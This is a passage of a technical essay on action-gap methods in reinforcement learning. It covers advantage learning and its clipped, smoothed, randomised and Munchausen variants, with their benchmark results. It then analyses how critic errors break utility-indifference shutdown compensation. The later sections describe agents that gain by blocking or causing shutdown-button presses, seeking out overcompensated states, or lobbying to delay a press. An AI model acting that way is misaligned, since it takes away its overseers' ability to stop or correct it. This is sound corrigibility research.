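Bellemare and colleagues first tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle, which the agent had to balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away. The agent acted every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually took at least 50,000 steps (more than eight minutes), so no single action mattered much.

Six numbers described the bicycle's position and motion. The critic stored values on a grid with ten points for each number, a million points in all, and interpolated between them. The grid was coarse compared with the movement in one step. A cell spanned 36 degrees of the angle to the goal, and one step usually changed that angle by less than 0.2 degrees. The agent therefore spent most of its time far from any point where the critic stored a value.

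A bicycle almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the researchers replaced the probability of staying in the same state with an interpolation weight. A bicycle that starts at a grid point is still very close to it after a hundredth of a second, so that point has most of the weight in the interpolated value. With a weight of 0.95 and their discount factor of 0.99, the basic formula makes the gap about 17 times as large. The researchers computed the values by applying each operator to all grid points at once, using simulated next states, so the comparison didn't depend on how well an agent explored.

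The consistent operator needed fewer rounds of updates than the Bellman operator to produce policies that kept the bicycle upright and reached the goal. The Bellman operator's early policies circled the goal endlessly. On a coarser grid with eight points per dimension, the consistent operator still produced a policy that reached the goal, but the Bellman operator never did. Advantage learning and its persistent version, both with α = 0.1, also beat the Bellman operator, though they looked slightly less stable on the coarser grid.

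Bellemare and colleagues attribute the better choices between grid points to the lower values of worse actions at the grid points. Wider gaps can't be the whole explanation, because if every gap at every grid point grew by the same factor and the state values stayed the same, interpolation would rank the actions as before. But the consistent operator widens gaps unevenly, and the interpolated values also feed into later updates. Either effect could have changed the policy.

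### Atari games

The larger test ran the DQN agent on 60 Atari games, with only the learning rule changed. The games run at 60 frames a second, and the agent chose an action every four frames. The researchers picked α by trying seven values on five games, then used that value for the other 55.

In the main comparison, each agent trained for 100 million frames, about 19 days of continuous play, with 10 independent trials per game. To make the games less predictable, the simulator ignored the agent's chosen action on a quarter of frames and repeated its previous action. At the 99% confidence level, advantage learning scored higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one, *Atlantis*, with no clear difference on the other 22. Persistent advantage learning scored higher than DQN on 35 games and lower on one, *James Bond*. It scored higher than advantage learning on 16 games and lower on 6.

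The percentage gains come from a separate experiment that used the original DQN settings, with 200 million frames, no ignored actions and only three trials per game. The median improvement over DQN was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the persistent version. The mean improvements were higher, at 27.0% and 32.5%, because scores rose severalfold on a few games.

| Game | DQN | Advantage learning | Persistent advantage learning |
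|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,075 | 12,852 | 19,565 |
| Space Invaders | 2,067 | 3,461 | 3,278 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,410 | 9,541 | 10,254 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Assault | 4,574 | 3,662 | 3,304 |
| Chopper Command | 8,196 | 5,431 | 5,735 |

Bellemare and colleagues present the learning curves for *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* as typical, but both games were among the five they used to choose α. Plain DQN had the highest scores on *Assault* and *Chopper Command*.

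To check that the gaps had widened, the researchers recorded one episode of *Space Invaders* played by a trained DQN agent and used all three critics to value the same states. Both new critics had markedly larger action gaps than DQN throughout the episode. This confirms that the mechanism works in a neural network, at least in one game. But the updates are designed to widen the estimated gap, so a wider gap doesn't show that the critics ranked more actions correctly.

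The new critics also gave lower state values, although exact updates in a table would have left these values unchanged. Bellemare and colleagues consider the lower values more realistic and suggest that wider gaps reduce maximisation bias, which is greatest when actions have nearly equal values. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

These scores are now out of date. The *Asterix* score has risen most: *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports 608,829 after 200 million frames, for an agent that trains on a desktop PC. Part of the original lead over DQN may also have come from a weak baseline. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) found that DQN's Atari scores improved dramatically when its optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, was replaced with the newer Adam. When both used Adam, advantage learning still did better than DQN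 across the 60 games, though not on *Asterix*, where it averaged about 13,000 and DQN about 15,000.

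## Where widening the gap fails, and the refinements

Advantage learning lowers the stored value of every action except the one the critic currently ranks first. If the critic ranks the wrong action first, the right one loses value at each update. With exact updates to a table, the right action always recovers eventually. But recovery can take a long time, and an agent that learns from limited experience may stop training before then.

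### Pushing down the right action

Let G be the true gap between two actions, let g be the lead that the critic wrongly gives the worse one, and assume that the values of later states have settled. One round of advantage learning changes the wrong lead from g to αg − G. The right action therefore moves ahead after

ln(1 + (1 − α)g/G) / ln(1/α)

rounds, rounded up. For the machine, with α = 0.9, a true gap of 2 and a wrong lead of 10, this gives the four rounds counted earlier. If the true gap were 0.01, it would need 44 rounds, or 239 with α = 0.99, while the ordinary Bellman operator always needs one. The delay is therefore longest in states with small gaps, where advantage learning is supposed to help most.

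Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the reward that an agent loses after K rounds:

loss ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × [2γ^K V_max + α × the sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(K−k−1) Δ_k].

V_max is the largest possible value. Δ_k is the largest gap, across all states in round k, between the critic's highest action value and its value for the truly best action. If the critic always ranks the right action first, every Δ_k is zero and so is the sum. An upper bound can't prove that advantage learning loses more reward than the Bellman operator, but their chain of 11 states gives an example. The best policy is always to move left, because the left end gives a reward of 3. However, the states on the way there give −1, while the states on the right give 1. All values start at zero, so the critic at first rates moving right higher in most states. The Bellman operator found the best policy after 78 rounds and advantage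 learning after 138.

Those updates covered every action in every round. An agent that learns by trial updates only the values of the actions it takes, and it seldom takes an action whose value its critic has lowered. Kozuno and colleagues trained agents this way on a similar chain, using a softened form of advantage learning. With α = 1, the critic still gave the wrong action the higher value in a broad stretch of the chain after 2,500 episodes, because moving left had lost so much value early on. With α = 0.8, the agent learned faster and did better than with ordinary value iteration. The slow learning at α = 1 disappeared when the agent took more random actions.

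### Correcting only small gaps

Clipped advantage learning, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, leaves out the deduction where the stored gap is already large:

T_clip Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − α × (V(s) − Q(s,a)) if Q(s,a) − L ≥ c × (V(s) − L), and TQ(s,a) otherwise.

L is a lower bound on the action values, and c is a threshold between 0 and 1. The machine never earns a negative reward, so L can be 0. With c = 0.9, the deduction applies only to actions whose stored value is at least 90% of the highest. If the critic wrongly values complying at 100 and continuing at 80, advantage learning with α = 0.9 takes seven rounds to put continuing first. The clipped version takes one, because 80 is less than 90% of 100 and continuing therefore gets the ordinary Bellman update. A wrong lead of 5 would be too small to trigger the clipping, so the method speeds up the correction of large mistakes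 only.

The clipped operator meets both of Bellemare and colleagues' conditions, so it preserves the optimal state values and never ends with a gap smaller than the true one. Zhang and colleagues also prove that its final gap lies between those of the Bellman operator and advantage learning. They define the final gap as the lowest level to which the gap keeps returning, since it need not settle. When c = 0.9, the machine's gap cycles endlessly, as described earlier, but when c is 0.8 or below, it settles at 20, as it does under advantage learning.

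On the 11-state chain, the clipped version found the best policy after 113 rounds. Its average gap after 500 rounds was 15.71, about a tenth of the gap under advantage learning. Zhang and colleagues then trained neural networks on five MinAtar games (simplified versions of Atari games) and a helicopter game. Over five runs per game, clipped advantage learning improved on DQN's score by an average of 45.7%, compared with 20.3% for the original advantage learning. It beat the original on every game except *Freeway*, where all the methods scored about the same. M-DQN, an agent described below, averaged 44.4%, but five runs per game are too few to separate it from the clipped version.

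### Smoothing the target

Gan, Zhang and Tan (2022), in *Smoothing Advantage Learning*, keep the deduction everywhere but move each estimate only part of the way towards its new Bellman target:

T_SAL Q(s,a) = (1 − ω)Q(s,a) + ωTQ(s,a) − α × (V(s) − Q(s,a)).

With ω = 1, this is advantage learning. If 0 ≤ α < ω < 2/(1 + γ), exact updates converge to the right state values and keep all the actions in a state in their true order, including the worse ones among themselves. The final gap is

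G × ω / (ω − α).

With α = 0.9 and ω = 0.95, the machine's gap is 38, compared with 20 without smoothing, because each round keeps a share 1 − ω + α of the old gap, here 0.95 instead of 0.9. A wrong gap therefore also lasts longer. In the error bounds that Gan and colleagues derive, the effect of the starting values likewise fades more slowly than under advantage learning, but the limit on the accumulated error is lower. Smoothing also averages the noise in the best action's value, which the original deduction leaves unchanged.

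In the experiments, smoothing slowed learning at first but usually gave better final results. α and ω were tuned separately for each game, and results were averaged over five runs.

| Game | DQN | Advantage learning | Smoothing | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 189.1 | 224.7 | 234.3 | 220.3 |
| Asterix (MinAtar) | 22.2 | 21.1 | 35.4 | 25.8 |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | 18.9 | 20.3 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
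| Space Invaders (MinAtar) | 87.4 | 107.0 | 155.6 | 110.3 |
| Seaquest (MinAtar) | 25.3 | 28.3 | 34.7 | 41.2 |
| Freeway (MinAtar) | 60.8 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 61.5 |

Gan and colleagues attribute the improvement to timing. On *Asterix*, advantage learning with α = 0.9 produced very large gaps early in training, when the critic's rankings were least reliable, and the gaps shrank only later. Widening the gaps further by adjusting α did not raise its scores. With smoothing, the gaps ended up two to three times as wide as DQN's, and scores climbed fastest while the gaps were growing. That fits their explanation, but steadier targets alone could have raised the scores.

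### Randomising the strength

Lu and colleagues replace the constant α with a random number β_k, drawn afresh in each round:

T_β Q(s,a) = TQ(s,a) − β_k × (V(s) − Q(s,a)).

The draws must be independent, bounded and nonnegative, with a mean of at most 1. Individual draws may exceed 1, although a constant strength of 1.5 made the machine comply forever in the earlier example. Lu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, exact updates still lead to the optimal state values and to gaps at least as large as the true ones.

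Each round multiplies a wrong lead by the latest draw and then subtracts the true gap. A product of independent draws with a mean of at most 1 cannot grow without limit, so the repeated subtraction eventually eliminates the lead. For the main choice of distribution, uniform between 0 and 2, the typical factor per round is 2/e, or about 0.74, so wrong leads tend to shrink faster than with a constant factor of 0.9.

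Lu and colleagues also prove that more variable draws lead to more variable gaps, which they treat as a way to enlarge gaps. But two distributions with the same mean m, below 1, give the same average gap, G/(1 − m). The extra variation makes some gaps much wider and others narrower.

The experiments used Q-learning on four control problems, with the states divided into coarse grids. In the mountain-car problem, agents trained with the method needed 122.7 steps on average, compared with 129.9 for the Bellman operator and 127.6 for the consistent operator. The standard deviation fell from over 30 to about 7. On Lunar Lander the average score rose from −242 with the Bellman operator to −168, which is still poor, since good landings earn positive points. Drawing the strength at random between 0 and 2 also tended to do better than fixing it at the mean of 1, so the randomness itself seems to have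 helped. The experiments did not include advantage learning with a constant such as 0.9.

### Penalising changes to the policy

Gaps also widen in a family of methods that never set out to widen them. Instead of always taking the action with the highest value, the agent gives each action a probability:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / the sum of exp(Q(s,b)/τ) over all actions b.

The temperature τ sets how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With τ = 1 and values of 100 and 98, the machine would continue 88% of the time. This policy maximises expected value plus τ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Many agents are also penalised for changing their policy too quickly. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones.

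Kozuno and colleagues worked out the best policy when both terms apply. Its probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to the power α, times exp(new value/τ), where α is now the KL penalty's share of the two terms. For any two actions, taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + new gap/τ.

Multiplied by τ, this is the rule advantage learning uses to build up its gap, keeping a fraction α of the old gap and adding the new one. When an agent changes its policy only gradually, it accumulates evidence about which action is better, so its preferences grow in the same way as the stored gaps.

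Vieillard and colleagues get the same effect by adding ατ ln π(a|s) to the reward. They call the method Munchausen reinforcement learning, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair, because the agent learns from its own current policy. From the formula for π,

τ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − M(s),

where M(s) is τ times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, a smooth version of the highest Q-value. The added term is therefore the deduction from advantage learning with M(s) in place of V(s), and it becomes exactly that as τ approaches zero. With τ = 1 and α = 0.9, it lowers the machine's value for continuing by 0.11 and its value for complying by 1.91, a difference of 0.9 times the gap. Vieillard and colleagues prove that the method contains a hidden KL penalty of strength ατ and an entropy bonus of strength (1 − α)τ. The network never has to store the previous policy,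 which would be difficult to do exactly. They note that the update closely resembles conservative value iteration, a theoretical algorithm that Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya published in 2019.

The smooth maximum has a cost. Advantage learning with exact updates ranks the best action first however small the gap, but Kozuno and colleagues guarantee the right choice for their softened version only if the true gap exceeds

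γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − α)τ × ln(number of actions).

That threshold is about 0.02 with two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03. It is 0.86 with 18 actions and γ = 0.99. Below the threshold, the ranking may still be right, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Vieillard and colleagues state that the method multiplies gaps by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 19 at α = 0.9. But their update rule and Kozuno and colleagues' theorem both give a factor of 1/(1 − α), or 10, relative to the gap in the softened problem. The two factors cannot both be right, because Gan and colleagues prove that the final values of the two methods differ only by a constant, which does not affect gaps.

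In practice, the widening is also uneven. M-DQN, Vieillard and colleagues' version of DQN, treats any τ ln π below −1 as −1, so with α = 0.9 a single update can deduct at most 0.9. At their setting of τ = 0.03, a true gap of 0.05 grows about tenfold, to 0.5, but a true gap of 2 grows only to 2.9.

Across 60 Atari games, with three runs each, M-DQN's median score was 124% of a human player's, compared with 71% for the published DQN, and it scored higher than DQN on 53 games. Part of that lead came from the Adam optimiser, but M-DQN still did best when all the agents used Adam. An agent with the entropy bonus but without the added log-policy term did no better than DQN with Adam, so random action choice alone does not explain the result. On *Asterix*, M-DQN scored about 20,000, while advantage learning fell behind DQN. Advantage learning's gaps were wider than M-DQN's but less stable. Vieillard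 and colleagues suggest that uniform gaps across states may matter more than wide ones, but they caution that one game cannot settle this.

Later work has extended the idea to other measures of entropy. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) uses the link with advantage learning to keep the hidden penalty under a more general entropy. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) generalises the penalty itself, but requires an approximation. *ShiQ* (2025), which brings Bellman updates back to the training of language models, cites the Munchausen method.

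### Noise averages out, but bias does not

The hidden penalty also changes how errors add up. For α = 1, Vieillard and colleagues bound the loss after k rounds by 2/(1 − γ) times the largest entry of the average error, plus a term that shrinks as 1/k. The bound for ordinary value iteration instead sums the sizes of the errors, with more weight on recent ones. Errors of +1 and −1 cancel in the average but not in this sum. For α below 1, Kozuno and colleagues prove a similar bound that gives older errors less weight and also covers advantage learning.

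These bounds concern lost reward. The following calculation, which is the author's own and not a published result, traces what happens to a single gap. Hold the best action's value exact, and let each update add an error n_k to the value of a worse action. Advantage learning carries a fraction α of the accumulated error d_k into the next round:

d_(k+1) = αd_k + n_k.

If the errors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the accumulated error settles at a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − α²). The gap meanwhile grows to G/(1 − α). Relative to the gap, the noise therefore falls by a factor of

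√((1 + α)/(1 − α)),

which is about 4.4 at α = 0.9. A constant error b, however, builds up to b/(1 − α), exactly as the gap does, and its size relative to the gap never changes.

| α | Gap multiplied by | Noise multiplied by | Reduction in noise relative to gap | Reduction in bias relative to gap | Rounds until half of an old estimate has faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
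| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 1 | 69 |

If the machine's errors are normally distributed with σ = 2, an ordinary critic ranks complying above continuing in 16% of rounds. Advantage learning with α = 0.9 makes this mistake about once in 150,000 rounds. But if the errors overvalue complying by 3 at every update, the ordinary critic rates complying higher by 1, and advantage learning increases that incorrect gap to 10.

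Multiplying the stored gap by 1 − α makes the source of the benefit clear. The result is

(1 − α) × (latest estimate + α × the one before + α² × the one before that + …),

where each estimate is the gap that an ordinary Bellman update would have given in that round. Advantage learning thus takes an exponential average of ordinary gap estimates and stores it on a larger scale. At α = 0.9, the average is as steady as a plain average of 19 independent estimates.

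Widening the gap slows adaptation. If the better of two actions becomes the worse one by the same margin, a fully widened gap takes seven rounds to reverse at α = 0.9 and 69 at α = 0.99. In a deep network, a round lasts roughly as long as the agent keeps one frozen copy of the network for calculating targets. The DoubleDQN agent that Schaul and colleagues studied refreshes its copy every 120,000 frames, so seven rounds would take 840,000 frames, or nearly four hours of play.

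The independence assumption is generous to advantage learning. Errors in a neural network can persist because states share parameters, and an error that lasts much longer than 1/(1 − α) rounds behaves like a bias. A critic that is too coarse to reproduce the gap is a further problem, because the deduction depends on the gap that the critic already stores. If the network learns only half of any gap in its targets, the stored gap settles at

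½G / (1 − ½α).

With G = 2 and α = 0.9, the learned gap is 1.8, compared with 1 for the same network without advantage learning. The gap less than doubles, whereas in theory exact updates would increase it tenfold. If the network learns none of the gap, advantage learning doesn't widen it at all.

The averaging also doesn't remove maximisation bias, which is already in each target. Kozuno and colleagues built a small problem with 100 actions in every state, where going left leads to noisy rewards that average −0.1. Ordinary value iteration and advantage learning both showed the bias. With moderate settings of α and the temperature, the softened version avoided it and still learned quickly.

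A wider gap gives its full benefit when the error comes after learning. In *Robust Iterative Value Conversion*, Kadokawa, Kodera and colleagues (2024) trained a robot that ran its policy on a low-power chip. After every policy update, they had to convert the network into a form the chip could run, and the conversion error could change which action ranked highest. They widened the gaps with Kozuno and colleagues' operator and also trained the network at the chip's lower numerical precision. The robot learned its task when they used both measures and failed when they used neither, so we can't tell from that comparison how much the wider gaps contributed. The reasoning is still sound for any conversion error that doesn't grow with the gap.

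### Unstable rankings and exploration

One objection is that unstable rankings help agents explore, through the policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured. Churn may do this better than occasional random actions, because the agent can follow a changed preference for several steps, whereas it can undo a random action at the next one. Churn also tends to favour actions that look nearly as good as the best, the same actions that advantage learning pushes down. Steadying the ranking could therefore leave an agent with too little variety in its experience, and if the right action has been wrongly pushed down, the agent might never try it often enough to correct the mistake.

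Schaul and colleagues' experiments answer much of this. Even with the lower churn of advantage learning, an agent still trained successfully without deliberate random actions after the start of training. In a separate test, DoubleDQN acted on a copy of its network that was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, and it kept most of the exploration benefit, although performance in some games improved with more frequent refreshing. DQN therefore produces far more churn than exploration needs. Where advantage learning removes too much churn, the designer can add random actions back, as Kozuno and colleagues' chain experiment suggests, without making the stored values less stable.

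## How critic error enters the compensation term

Errors too small to change an agent's ranking of actions can still change the compensation it receives for a shutdown. In the running example, the machine's future is worth V_N = 100 if it continues and V_S = 98 if it complies with the shutdown request, so the correct compensation C is 2. When a critic estimates both values, the compensation error is

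e = (error in V_N) − (error in V_S).

If a critic overestimates both values by 5, the compensation is still correct. But overestimating V_N by 1 and underestimating V_S by 1 raises the compensation from 2 to 4, even though each estimate is within about 1% of the true value.

### From two value errors to one payment error

If the two errors have standard deviations σ_N and σ_S and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of e is

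√(σ_N² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Nσ_S).

Suppose, for illustration, that each error has a standard deviation of 1% of the value, which would be excellent for most critics. Then σ_N is 1 and σ_S is 0.98. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of e is 1.40, or 70% of C. If they are also normally distributed, the compensation is negative about 8% of the time and acts as a penalty. With a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.44, which is still 22% of C.

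The correlation between the errors therefore matters as much as the accuracy of either value. Errors should cancel best when one network estimates both values and the two futures share most of their rewards. There is less reason to expect cancellation with separate networks, or with reward functions that depend on different features of the world. If presses are rare, the critic also has little experience of what happens after one. If that raises the error in V_S to 3% while V_N stays at 1%, independent errors give e a standard deviation of 3.1, which is larger than C.

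Reward that doesn't depend on the shutdown makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, finished work added 1,000 to both values, making them 1,100 and 1,098, and left C at 2. If the critic's errors in the two values are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1% of the value, e has a standard deviation of 15.5.

The agent corrects such errors only slowly through experience. After a press, it sees what it receives under the shutdown reward but never what it would have received by continuing, so it cannot tell from any single episode whether the compensation was right.

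### How large an error changes the agent's behaviour

With a payment of C + e, the agent's future after a press is worth V_S + C + e, which equals V_N + e. As before, let p be the probability of a press if the agent leaves the button alone, q the probability if it interferes, and k the cost of interfering. Leaving the button alone is worth V_N + pe, and interfering is worth V_N + qe − k. Interfering comes out ahead by

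(q − p)e − k.

The agent therefore gains by preventing presses when it expects the compensation to be too low by more than k/|p − q|, and by causing them when it expects the compensation to be too high by more than that.

Suppose there is an even chance of a press, and the machine can either block it or make it certain. Either action lowers the value by 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the compensation is 1.4 too low, leaving the button alone is worth 99.3 and blocking the press is worth 99.9. If it is 1.4 too high, making the press certain is worth 101.3, compared with 100.7 for leaving the button alone.

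With normally distributed errors, |e| exceeds 0.2 about 89% of the time if the errors in the two values are independent, and 65% of the time if their correlation is 0.9. In half of these cases the machine has a reason to block the press, and in the other half it has a reason to cause it. To keep |e| below 0.2 in 95% of cases, the critic would need errors of about 0.07% in each value if they are independent, or 0.23% if their correlation is 0.9. For errors of 1% to meet that target, their correlation would have to reach 0.995.

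This test depends on the absolute size of the error, so a large C isn't automatically safe. The table applies the same 1% errors to several kinds of shutdown, with a 50% chance of a press. The errors are independent except in the second row. For permanent shutdown, V_S is zero and the critic estimates it without error.

| Case | C | Standard deviation of e | As a share of C | Chance that interfering pays if k = 0.1 | Chance if k = 0.4 |
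|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief stop | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 89% | 57% |
| Brief stop, correlation 0.9 | 2 | 0.44 | 22% | 65% | 7% |
| Holtman's factory, if it ran for ever | 100 | 2.2 | 2.2% | 93% | 72% |
| Permanent shutdown | 100 | 1.0 | 1% | 84% | 42% |
| One-step pause, γ = 0.999 | 10 | 141 | 1,410% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The relative error is 1% for permanent shutdown and 70% for the brief stop, but when k is 0.1, the chance that the agent gains by interfering is nearly the same in both cases. Increasing the penalty for interference helps most when the errors largely cancel, as in the second row.

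The relative error shows how much of the original incentive is left. Without compensation, the machine would gain 49.9 by blocking a permanent shutdown, but with a payment that is 1 too low, it gains only 0.4. For the brief stop, the gain is 0.9 without compensation and still 0.6 with a payment that is 1.4 too low. In about 15% of cases, |e| is larger than C, so the wrong payment gives the machine a stronger reason to interfere than no payment would.

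An agent that always takes the best action will act on a gain of 0.4 as readily as on one of 49.9. An agent that samples its action from a softmax with a temperature of 1, and has only these two options, would block the permanent shutdown 60% of the time for a gain of 0.4.

### Errors that the agent shares

So far, the agent has known the true value of a press. If it only has estimates, but plans with the same ones that set its payment, the error disappears from its calculations. It expects V_S after the press plus a payment of V_N − V_S, which add up to its own estimate of V_N, however wrong the two estimates are. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that designers must calculate indifference in the agent's model of the world where it differs from the true one. Holtman similarly argues that his proofs carry over to an agent that is still learning, if its model is consistent enough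 at each moment.

A learned critic may not have that consistency. Bootstrapping pushes the estimates for successive states towards agreement, but with shared parameters they rarely agree exactly. The agent decides whether to interfere before any button press, using its estimates for that earlier state, which have their own errors. A compensation term that exactly matches the agent's later estimates can therefore still be too high or too low according to its earlier ones.

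The agent also learns from the rewards it receives. Suppose designers freeze the critic that sets the compensation, so that the agent can't influence it through further training. If that critic values V_S at 99, the compensation is 1 instead of 2. After enough presses, an agent that keeps learning will find that a press leaves it with 99 in total, while an unpressed button is worth 100. The frozen critic was consistent with the agent's beliefs at the start, but the compensation doesn't adjust as those beliefs improve. If the critic also keeps learning, its error in V_S can shrink, but the compensation then changes with every update.

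### A near-tie by design

Farahmand's theorem proves that a greedy agent loses little reward when it confuses two nearly equal actions, but such a mistake can still disable the shutdown button. With correct compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 100 to the machine and blocking it is worth 99.9. A machine that blocks the button by mistake loses 0.1, a thousandth of its total reward, and the people who wanted to stop it are left with a button that doesn't work.

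The theorem's fast rate also depends on small gaps being rare. Compensation creates a small gap in every state where interfering loses the agent little reward, because it is meant to remove the agent's stake in the outcome. Training on reward then does little to correct a wrong choice, and even with exact compensation the critic must detect a gap of only k. If the machine's estimates of 100 and 99.9 each have independent errors of 1%, it ranks blocking first 47% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.9, it still does so 41% of the time.

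*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much can depend on such a small margin. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system is uncertain what a human values and learns it from the human's behaviour. In Carey's toy games, the system has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the course that the faulty system prefers lowers the human's reward by 50.

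The system obeys a shutdown order whenever it is in a state where the button works, but it can take a detour that avoids that state. If it shuts down, it is compensated with the reward it would have expected from continuing from that state. If the detour slightly lowers the system's reward, the system enters the button state, and the human can stop it when it is faulty and achieve an average payoff of 0.9. If the detour slightly raises the reward, the faulty system takes it, and the human's expected payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives. Carey considers a slight gain from the detour just as realistic as a slight loss, since the system might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

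These games involve no learned values. The compensation exactly equals what the system expects from continuing, and the outcome changes only because k changes sign. Critic error can also move the agent across the same threshold. If the agent faces an even chance of a press, compensation that is 0.2 too low affects its decision to block as much as a benefit of 0.1 from blocking.

Perfect indifference doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent's choice is then undefined. Carey objects to having the agent defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, because a perfectly compensated agent would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would have to defer constantly and lose its autonomy. With learned values, a rule for exact ties would hardly ever apply, since two noisy estimates are almost never equal.

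### Seeking out overpaid states

Payment errors that average zero across states may not average zero for the agent, because the agent can influence where a press happens. Suppose a press is possible in any of 100 states, C is 2 in each, and the payment errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1.40. The largest overpayment averages about 3.5. An agent that can easily reach the state with that error and cause a press there receives about 5.5 instead of 2.

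| States to choose from | Average best overpayment, independent value errors | With a correlation of 0.9 between V_N and V_S errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The largest overcompensation the agent can find grows slowly with the number of states, but it soon exceeds a threshold of 0.2. A neural network usually makes similar errors on neighbouring states, which leaves fewer independent chances of a large overcompensation. If the 100 states formed ten groups with identical errors, the largest overcompensation would be 2.2 instead of 3.5. The agent can also look for states where shutdown is undercompensated and disable the button before entering them.

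Maximisation bias also comes from selecting the highest of several noisy numbers, but experience can correct it. An agent that moves to an overvalued state receives less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. When the compensation for a state is too high, however, the agent does receive the excess, so training reinforces the choice. If the machine resumed work after each press and could collect excess compensation of 3.5 at every step, the excess would have a present value of 35, more than a third of what it earns by working.

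Holtman warns of this kind of selection in agents with imperfect world models. Unless such an agent discounts uncertain predictions, it has an incentive to seek out situations where prediction noise makes utility look highest. A flawed model can also make the sabotage device from his simulations a problem again. That device raised the compensation by lowering V(R_S). Shielding the agent's computer might prevent any real device from detecting which reward function the agent runs on. But if the agent wrongly believes its device will work, the calculated V(R_S) still falls and the compensation still rises.

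Holtman's defence against a device that could work is a threshold like the one above. Good enough shielding would make the difference between the two opposing value terms smaller than the value the agent would lose by building any detector, so the agent would have no reason to build one. This argument needs a limit on the largest difference the agent can bring about, not just the average, because an agent that can choose its situation will choose one where the difference is larger than average.

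### Large margins instead of ties

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a bound for learned safety terms, but the bound applies to a design that avoids ties. The agent has five separate utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Fixed weights make the safety terms outweigh anything the agent could gain from the task by violating them. The designer chooses the weights and so decides how much utility the agent loses for each kind of failure.

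The argument behind the bound is short. If a failure always costs at least Δ, a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best can fail with a probability of at most ε/Δ. For three kinds of failure, Nayebi obtains

probability of failure ≤ ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned total utility. If all three margins are 4, the learned utility is accurate to within 0.05 and planning is perfect, the bound is 15%. Doubling the margins halves it.

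Under utility indifference, blocking the button is worth only k less to the machine than leaving it alone. With k = 0.1, a policy whose value is within 0.1 of the best could block the button every time, so a bound of this form does not rule out blocking.

The bound has limits of its own. The abstract describes learning to a given mean-squared error, but the theorems assume a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. That is a much stronger requirement. The version for agents that act over many steps also requires every margin to exceed

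2Uγ/(1 − γ),

where U is the largest total utility the weights allow in one step. The smallest of the three margins is always less than the fourth of the five weights, and U is always more than four times that weight. Both can be true only if γ is below 1/9, whereas most agents use a discount factor of 0.9 or more.

### Wrong payments in exact simulations

No published experiment appears to have trained a critic to estimate V_N − V_S, compensated an agent by that estimate when its shutdown button was pressed, and measured how far the compensation was from the correct amount. The closest evidence comes from Holtman's simulations, in which the agent doesn't learn. It predicts the future by running a copy of the program that simulates its world, so its values are exact apart from rounding. The agent didn't lobby in those runs, which shows that correct compensation works in that world, but not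 that a learned estimate would.

Two of Holtman's variants give the wrong compensation by construction. One gives only 90% of the correct amount. Holtman tried this because full compensation left the agent indifferent to building a second assembly line that nobody could stop. With reduced compensation, what happens after the press still slightly affects the agent's choices, so it built a line that it could stop. But it also spent two steps lobbying to delay the press, which came two steps later than in a comparable run with full compensation.

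The other variant overcompensates the agent. It calculates both values from one step before the press, so it scores the agent's last action again under each reward function. If that action produced nine petrol cars, they count for 2 each under the normal reward and −2 each under the shutdown reward, which adds 36 to the compensation. This leads the agent to lobby for an earlier press, but only when its lobbying is effective enough. In the runs shown, it lobbied when each lobbying action moved the press by a full step, but not when each moved it by half a step or less.

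Discounting explains that pattern. The press would have happened anyway, so the agent could gain only by collecting the bonus sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 36 one step earlier is worth at most 3.6. Each time the agent lobbies, it gives up the reward of 2 it would have received for building a petrol car. Bringing the press forward by one step is therefore worth one lobbying action but not two. An overpayment can distort the timing of a press without affecting whether it happens.

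The factory also shows how accurate a learned payment would need to be. The exactly compensated agent left the button alone because disabling it would have cut one step's production by 1%, a loss of only 0.2. In that run the button was pressed a few steps after the agent had the chance to disable it, so a shortfall in the payment would have been discounted by about a third. A shortfall of just over 0.3 would therefore have made disabling the button worthwhile. If the factory ran for ever, C would be 100, and the critic would have to estimate it to within about 0.3%.

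In the first version of Holtman's simulator, floating-point inaccuracies made the press happen one step late in a few runs. He doesn't say whether the inaccuracies affected the agent's comparison of values or only the timing of the press.

### Learned payments

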